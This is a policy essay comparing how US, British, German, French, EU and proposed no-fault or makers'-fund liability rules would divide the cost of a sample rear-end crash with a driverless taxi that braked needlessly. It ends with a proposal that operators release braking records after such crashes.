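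California voters have repeatedly rejected no-fault proposals. In 1988 insurers and their allies put two measures related to no-fault on the ballot as alternatives to Proposition 103, and both lost by about three to one. Another lost in 1996, with 65% against. Insurers spent a record $63 million in 1988 trying to defeat Proposition 103, but it passed. The side that spends the most does not always get the rules it wants. Spending has more influence in a legislature, where few people follow a bill on comparative fault, than in a referendum on the price of car insurance.

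Rosenfield also foresaw a conflict of interest. If one insurer covers both motorists and a maker of driving software, it may prefer to treat each crash as the motorist's fault. Waymo's paid claims show no clear sign of this so far, but an insurer that covers a large fleet would have little reason to question the rule of thumb about rear-end crashes.

### What Congress and the states have done

States have given makers of automated cars only narrow protection from liability. The American Association for Justice notes with disapproval that Florida protects the original manufacturer of a car that another company converts to drive itself. This seems fair in most cases. If a software company fits its own driving system to an ordinary car and the system brakes for no reason, the carmaker did not cause the fault, and the injured person can still sue the software company. The protection would matter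 more if the converting company were insolvent.

A federal law could do much more, depending on how it treats state claims. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote and a Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, but neither became law. Both would have given federal regulators control over the design and performance of driverless cars and overridden state laws on those subjects, while leaving licensing, insurance and traffic law to the states. The Chamber's paper called the override essential because 41 states had considered their own legislation.

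Trial lawyers feared that companies would use a federal safety standard as a defence in state courts, and they had a precedent. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. Federal rules let carmakers choose among several kinds of protection, and the Supreme Court held that her claim conflicted with that choice. Honda won even though the federal car-safety statute provides that meeting a standard does not exempt anyone from common-law liability.

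A clause that preserves state claims is therefore not a complete guarantee, and anyone judging a driverless-car bill also has to consider the federal standards that would follow. If regulators set a range of acceptable braking thresholds and let companies choose within it, a driver who claimed that a taxi braked too readily might lose for the same reason as the driver in *Geier*, before a jury heard the evidence. If regulators only set a minimum, such as a requirement to stop for pedestrians, a claim over needless stops would probably survive. Courts presume that Congress does not mean to displace state law unless it makes that purpose clear, so silence alone would probably not bar the claim.

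### Ride-hailing companies and AI developers

Ride-hailing companies have lobbied on two subjects that affect how much an injured person receives, whatever the fault rule. The first is insurance. In October 2025 California cut the cover these companies must carry for passengers hurt by uninsured drivers from $1 million to $60,000 a person and $300,000 a crash. Uber and Lyft supported the change, and the governor signed it together with a law that lets their drivers unionise. A passenger seriously injured by an uninsured driver can now claim much less from this cover.

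Uber also funded a ballot proposal in Nevada to limit injury lawyers' fees to 20% of what their clients recover. The state's Supreme Court struck it down in January 2025 because its description would have misled voters. A lawyer who charges a third earns about $6,700 on a $20,000 claim. The limit would have cut that to $4,000 and left the client with the other $2,700, provided a lawyer still took the case. Lawyers would be most likely to turn away small claims with disputed fault, such as one from a driver who hit a taxi that stopped for no reason. Trial lawyers who oppose such limits are protecting their income, but they may still be right that some injured people would be worse off.

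Some bills on AI developers favour claimants and others favour developers. California's AB 316 favours claimants by stopping a defendant from blaming an AI system's autonomy. In Congress, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025 proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would do nearly the reverse. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors that occur when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its tool, if the developer has published technical information about how the system works and where it fails. The vaccine law makes a similar exchange, but with a fund instead of disclosure. Disclosure could help a doctor decide when to distrust a flag on a scan, but it would not pay a patient whose cancer the software missed. That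 patient would have a claim only against the doctor, who might have been no more careless than any colleague using the same software.

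## Rules that would put the first cost elsewhere

Under fault rules, an injured person is paid only after an adjuster or a jury decides who was careless. Legislators can instead name someone who must pay the injured person first and leave any argument about blame for later. These rules mostly protect an automated car's passengers and the people it hits, and often provide less to a driver who runs into it.

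In the sample crash, the driver behind is 60% at fault and loses $100,000, and the taxi company is 40% at fault and loses $30,000. Some of these rules treat kinds of loss differently, so suppose the driver's loss is $60,000 in medical bills and lost wages, $30,000 for pain and $10,000 in car repairs. In a US state with a 51% bar, the driver bears $118,000 and the company $12,000.

### Britain: the insurer pays, then recovers

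Britain compensates road victims through negligence law and compulsory insurance. Morgan explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that this arrangement works poorly when a machine causes the accident, because there is no negligent driver to insure. Parliament responded with the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which requires a vehicle's insurer to compensate the victim when the vehicle causes or partly causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

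The driver in the sample crash would claim from the taxi's insurer and would have to show that the unneeded braking helped cause the collision. The insurer would deduct the driver's share of the blame. British courts reduce awards by the amount they think fair and have no level of blame above which a claimant gets nothing, so the driver would receive $40,000. The insurer could then claim that money from anyone else liable to the driver, such as the maker of a defective braking system. An insurer can afford an expert more easily than the driver can, especially if it covers a whole fleet.

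This is a real improvement for the driver, but much depends on the word "caused", which the Act leaves courts to interpret, as the law firm Burness Paull (2018) pointed out. A taxi waiting at a red light has hardly caused the crash when someone runs into it, but one that stops suddenly for a plastic bag probably has. The driver still needs evidence about the braking to show which happened.

The deduction for the victim's carelessness is awkward too. Henderson Chambers' *The Law Commission publishes Automated Vehicles report* (2022) explains that a court must imagine that the victim is suing someone other than the insurer, and then that the insurer is at fault because of how the vehicle behaved. These assumptions give the court something to weigh against that carelessness. Many lawyers had hoped for a clearer rule, but the Law Commissions, which advise the government on reform, did not propose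 one.

The Act does not cover damage to the automated vehicle itself, so the company would have to sue the driver for negligence to recover its own $30,000. The provision that treats the car's behaviour as somebody's fault applies only to the victim's claim against the insurer. Unless the driver can prove that the company was careless, a court might therefore order the driver to pay the full $30,000 instead of $18,000. The driver's total cost would then be $90,000, compared with $78,000 if the court reduced both claims.

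The legal scholar Goudkamp describes other gaps in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, a chapter on the Act. A car that has parked itself in a dangerous place is probably not "driving itself", so a driver who hit it would still have to prove negligence. Goudkamp also notes that British courts already demand more care from motorists than most of them take, which makes the old fault rule close to strict liability. That standard would also count against a driver who was following too closely.

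The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a system for authorising self-driving vehicles, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It keeps the scheme under which insurers pay first. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026 and that limits on marketing terms such as "self-driving" start on 7 January 2027. A consultation on the safety principles closed in September 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the government expects the whole Act to be working in the second half of 2027.

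Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had used the driverless permit route by September 2026. The cars that the British developer Wayve supplies to Uber have private-hire licences, which require a human driver. If the driver has to monitor the system, the car does not count as driving itself under the 2018 Act, and a claim over needless braking would go to the driver's insurer as ordinary negligence.

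### Germany and France: liability without a careless driver

In Germany the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, is liable for harm that arises from its operation even if nobody was careless. The Road Traffic Act makes an exception for force majeure, and victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. This rule never depended on there being a driver, so a passenger or pedestrian injured by a driverless taxi has a simple claim against the taxi company, which is its keeper.

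In Germany, when two vehicles collide, each keeper is strictly liable to the other, and the court divides the loss according to how far each side caused the crash. The courts also apply a version of the rear-driver presumption, so a driver who cannot explain running into the car in front normally bears the whole loss, which is $130,000 in the sample crash. The ordinary risk that any car creates is not enough to shift part of the loss to the keeper of the car in front.

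The driver can change that result by proving that the taxi braked hard without a compelling reason, which the German traffic code forbids. The court could then divide the loss. If it split the loss 60/40, the driver would bear $78,000 and the company $52,000. The driver would not need to show why the software made the mistake. The company could try to prove that the accident was unavoidable, but that defence fails if the vehicle's equipment caused the accident.

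France's traffic law of 1985 requires a victim to show only that a motor vehicle was involved in the accident, which can be true of a stationary car or one that touched nobody. The law treats drivers differently from passengers, pedestrians and cyclists, who recover in full for their injuries unless their own fault was inexcusable and the only cause of the accident. The insurer must make an injured person an offer within eight months.

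A French court can reduce or refuse an injured driver's award because of the driver's own fault, which it judges without regard to how the other driver behaved. In the sample crash, following too closely therefore counts against the driver about equally whether the taxi stopped for a child or for a bag. If the court deducted 60%, the driver would receive $40,000, but it could deduct more. The French rule is much better for a driver who left a proper gap and still hit the taxi. That driver recovers everything without having to prove anything about the braking, while American drivers usually cannot afford to bring a claim that requires such proof.

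### Product claims in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which makes the victim prove the defect and leaves it unclear whether software counts as a product. The new directive expressly includes software and changes how a victim can prove a case.

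If the driver in the sample crash has a dashcam recording of the taxi stopping on an empty road, and that makes the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court must presume that the taxi was defective. It must also presume a defect if the harm came from an obvious malfunction, or if the taxi did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the driver needs to show only that a defect was likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

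These rules address the problem that the company has most of the evidence. A court can still reduce or refuse the award because of the driver's own fault. With a 60% reduction, the maker would pay $40,000. The driver also has to keep the case going long enough to get the evidence, and someone has to interpret it. A claim for a stiff neck may still not be worth the trouble. The taxi company cannot use the directive to recover its own $30,000, because only individuals can claim under it.

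If diagnostic software missed a patient's cancer, the patient could use the same presumptions against the software's maker. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not money lost in a bad deal, so it would not help the man whose agent bought a sponsorship in Davos.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. If a victim proved that a company had breached a duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the loss. The directive would have been little help to the driver behind a taxi, who struggles to prove the breach in the first place. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

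### Colorado: dividing fault between AI companies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI law, covers software that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. If someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision made on or after 1 January 2027, the court decides who pays by dividing fault between the software's developer and the business that used it, according to how much each was to blame.

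Suppose an employer's software screens out an applicant because of age, the applicant loses $100,000, and a court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer. The developer owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000. If the developer has no money, the applicant may receive only $40,000, because the law does not expand joint and several liability beyond what the state already allows. For generative AI, Nguyen and colleagues would instead let the victim collect the full loss from one careless company.

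The developer is liable only if the business used the software in a way the developer intended or advertised. Neither side can use a contract to make the other pay for discrimination it committed itself. This protects small businesses from having to accept such terms from a large developer, though a developer can still raise its price to cover the risk.

The law does not apply to road crashes. The closest decision it covers is an insurer's decision on a claim. A driver might be able to use the law if claims software undervalued their injury because of their sex or age. It would not help a driver whose only complaint was that the software always blames the rear driver.

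### No-fault insurance

Twelve US states had no-fault insurance when Abraham and Rabin (2019) described it in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. The injured person's own insurer pays medical bills and lost wages up to a limit, whoever caused the crash, but pays nothing for pain or property damage. People can sue for the rest only if their losses or injuries pass a set threshold.

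Suppose the driver's policy pays up to $50,000, the basic amount in New York. The driver's own insurer would pay that sum regardless of the gap or the braking. If the injury was serious enough, the driver could sue the taxi company for the other $50,000, but would recover nothing under a 51% bar because the driver was 60% at fault. The taxi company could still collect $18,000 for its sensors and bodywork, since no-fault rules don't restrict property claims.

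The driver gets money sooner and with much less trouble than in a lawsuit, but none of it comes from the taxi company, which still bears $12,000. Motorists, including those who never go near a driverless taxi, pay the rest through their premiums. However, no-fault would move the cost of the passenger's sprained wrist onto the fleet, because a vehicle's own insurer usually pays for injuries to its passengers even if another driver was to blame.

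The best argument for no-fault is that it avoids the cost of arguing about fault. Abraham and Rabin cite RAND studies from 1987 and 1991 in which lawyers' fees took 45 cents of every dollar spent on car-accident lawsuits, while a true no-fault system would have spent about seven cents on administration. In practice no-fault cost more than its supporters expected, partly because motor insurers had to pay medical bills before health insurers did. The British government considered a similar system for all vehicles before choosing the 2018 Act, but by Goudkamp's account it thought the change "would be too disruptive and costly at this stage".

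### A fund paid for by the makers

Abraham and Rabin, two American law professors, want the makers of automated cars to pay instead. They model their proposal on workers' compensation, under which employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault and employees give up the right to sue them. The system would start when a quarter of all registered vehicles were at SAE Level 4 or 5, and would cover any bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of such a vehicle.

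An injured person would send the claim to the car owner's insurer, which would pass it to a national fund. The fund would pay all medical expenses apart from small deductibles, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for pain from specified permanent or long-term injuries. Car makers would finance the fund, at first according to their market share and later according to how much it had paid out for their own cars. That would give each maker a reason to prevent crashes, including crashes that no court would have blamed on its software. Victims could no longer sue the maker for ordinary defects, though they could still seek punitive damages for egregious conduct.

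The driver behind the taxi is the hardest case for this scheme. Abraham and Rabin consider leaving people in conventional cars with their present claims, letting them use the fund, or making them buy no-fault cover for crashes with automated cars. In a shorter version, Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2018), they prefer either the fund or the compulsory cover to the present law.

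If the fund covered the driver, it would pay the $60,000 in bills and wages however fault was divided. It would probably pay nothing for pain unless the neck injury lasted, and nothing for the car. The driver would bear $40,000 of the injury and repair costs and, if the company kept its claim for property damage, another $18,000 for the taxi. The driver would still do better than under any of the other systems. With compulsory cover, the driver's own insurer would pay the $60,000, and the taxi's side would again bear only $12,000.

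Abraham and Rabin are uneasy about paying careless drivers from the fund. They suggest excluding a driver whose negligence was egregious if the automated car had little to do with the crash, and one of their examples is a rear-end collision with a car that has nearly stopped. Ordinary tailgating is probably not egregious, and the sample taxi was 40% at fault, so the driver would have a good argument for still being paid. But someone would have to decide whether the exclusion applied, which would bring back arguments about fault in the most common type of serious Waymo crash.

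Abraham and Rabin's proposal would also help human drivers by abolishing the right of people in automated cars to sue them for injuries. The passenger with the sprained wrist would claim from the fund instead, and the driver's insurer would not have to pay.

### The sample crash under each rule

In the table, the driver's side means the driver and the driver's insurers, and the taxi's side means the company, its insurer and the maker. The company recovers 60% of its own loss from the driver's side, except at the top of the British range.

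| Rule | Who pays the driver first | Who pays in the end | What the driver must prove | Driver's side bears | Taxi's side bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fault rule with 51% bar | Nobody | The driver | No proof helps at 60% fault | $118,000 | $12,000 |
| Britain, 2018 Act | Taxi's insurer, $40,000 | The insurer, or the maker if the insurer proves a defect | The braking partly caused the crash | $78,000 to $90,000 | $40,000 to $52,000 |
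| Germany | Taxi's insurer, $40,000 | The insurer, or the maker if there was a defect | The taxi braked hard without good reason | $78,000 | $52,000 |
| France, if the court deducts 60% | Taxi's insurer, $40,000 | The insurer, or the maker if there was a defect | The taxi was involved | $78,000 | $52,000 |
| EU product claim | Maker, $40,000 | The maker | A defect that caused the crash, with help from presumptions | $78,000 | $52,000 |
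| No-fault with $50,000 limit and 51% bar | Driver's own insurer, $50,000 | Motorists, through premiums | The injury and its cost | $118,000 | $12,000 |
| Makers' fund, open to the driver | The fund, $60,000 | Makers | The injury arose from the taxi's operation | $58,000 | $72,000 |
| Makers' fund, with compulsory cover for the driver | Driver's own insurer, $60,000 | Motorists, through premiums | The injury and its cost | $118,000 | $12,000 |

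The British, German, French and EU rules all produce about the same split as pure comparative negligence. An American state could achieve most of the same result by dropping its bar on recovery. The European rules also make proof easier, though some help much more than others. A driver who was partly careless gets the most from the makers' fund, and after that from whichever system makes it easiest to prove that the stop was unnecessary.

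### Prices, adoption and careful driving

Opponents of charging the makers expect higher prices. Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.66 injury crashes per million miles. If a fund had paid $20,000 for each crash, roughly the average for bodily-injury claims, the cost would have been 1.3 cents a mile. That is about seven cents for a five-mile trip, or about $160 a year for a private car driven 12,000 miles. Severe injuries and crashes with several victims would raise the figure, but it would have to be several times higher before many passengers noticed, and some of it would replace claims that the companies already pay.

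A related worry is that liability will delay safer cars. A delay would mean more crashes, since Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do. Abraham and Rabin expect the effect to be minimal because the profits are so large and because payments to a fund are more predictable than jury verdicts. Their proposal would also start only after a quarter of vehicles were automated, when the technology would already be established. They add that buyers could receive a tax credit for the extra cost of compensating people in conventional cars. The worry is more serious for a strict rule that applied from the first day, because one serious injury could ruin a small company with a few dozen cars.

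Of the objections, Abraham and Rabin take the effect on human drivers most seriously. Suppose the driver in the sample crash had left a proper gap but the crash had happened anyway, with all the fault on the company. Under pure comparative negligence, the driver's cost would fall from $78,000 to nothing. With access to the fund, it would fall only from $58,000 to $40,000, so careful driving would save the driver $18,000 instead of $78,000. The British, German and French rules keep more of this saving than the fund does, because the driver's own fault still reduces the award.

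Insurance already weakens drivers' financial reasons to be careful. No-fault insurers can also charge bad drivers more, although Abraham and Rabin cite doubts about how closely premiums follow a driver's record. No-fault therefore does weaken those incentives, but probably by less than the dollar figures suggest. A legislator who worried about this could let the fund pay drivers' medical bills in full and reduce only their compensation for lost wages according to fault, though this would lead to some arguments about percentages.

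### Releasing the braking data

A much smaller change would keep the present fault rules and make it cheaper to rebut the presumption that the rear driver is at fault. After a rear-end crash, the operator would have to give the other driver and that driver's insurer a short record of what its car did. If the operator refused or had lost the record, it could not rely on the presumption.

Regulators are already working out what such a record might contain. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, lists the data that international guidelines would probably require a car to store after a collision, including sensor data, the vehicle's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the software requested. The government is also considering a duty to disclose data to insurers when they need it to decide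 a claim fairly. Since 2017, Germany has required keepers of cars with automated driving functions to pass on stored data needed for a claim, but that record mainly shows when the person or the system was in control.

A driver who hit a taxi would need more than the software's braking request, which would show how hard the car braked but not why. The reason would be in sensor data that only an expert could interpret. The rule should also require a plain entry for how the software classified whatever it braked for, and for the distance and speed of the vehicle behind. An adjuster could read "unidentified object, full braking, following vehicle 1.1 seconds behind" in a minute, so someone could examine the stop in a claim for a few thousand dollars without first hiring an expert.

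In the sample crash, the adjuster might replace the presumption with the 60/40 split after seeing such a record. That would cut the driver's cost from $130,000 to $78,000 in Arizona, but only to $118,000 in Texas, where the driver's 60 percent share would still be over the bar. The record would also hurt many drivers' cases, since it would often show that the taxi stopped for a pedestrian or that the driver behind was much too close. That is no reason to withhold the record, which would settle many disputes early.

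Companies could object that the records contain trade secrets and pictures of passengers or passers-by. But a few seconds of numbers and one label reveal little of either, and the operator could keep the video unless a court ordered its release. Missing data is a harder problem. Keoghs, a law firm, notes in *Autonomous Vehicles Policy* that the rules on how long to keep records are clear, but that nobody has settled who should lose when a record is incomplete or withheld. If the driver still loses, an operator has a reason to delay finding a record that would hurt its case. Taking away the presumption would remove that reason without hurting an honest operator whose record survived.
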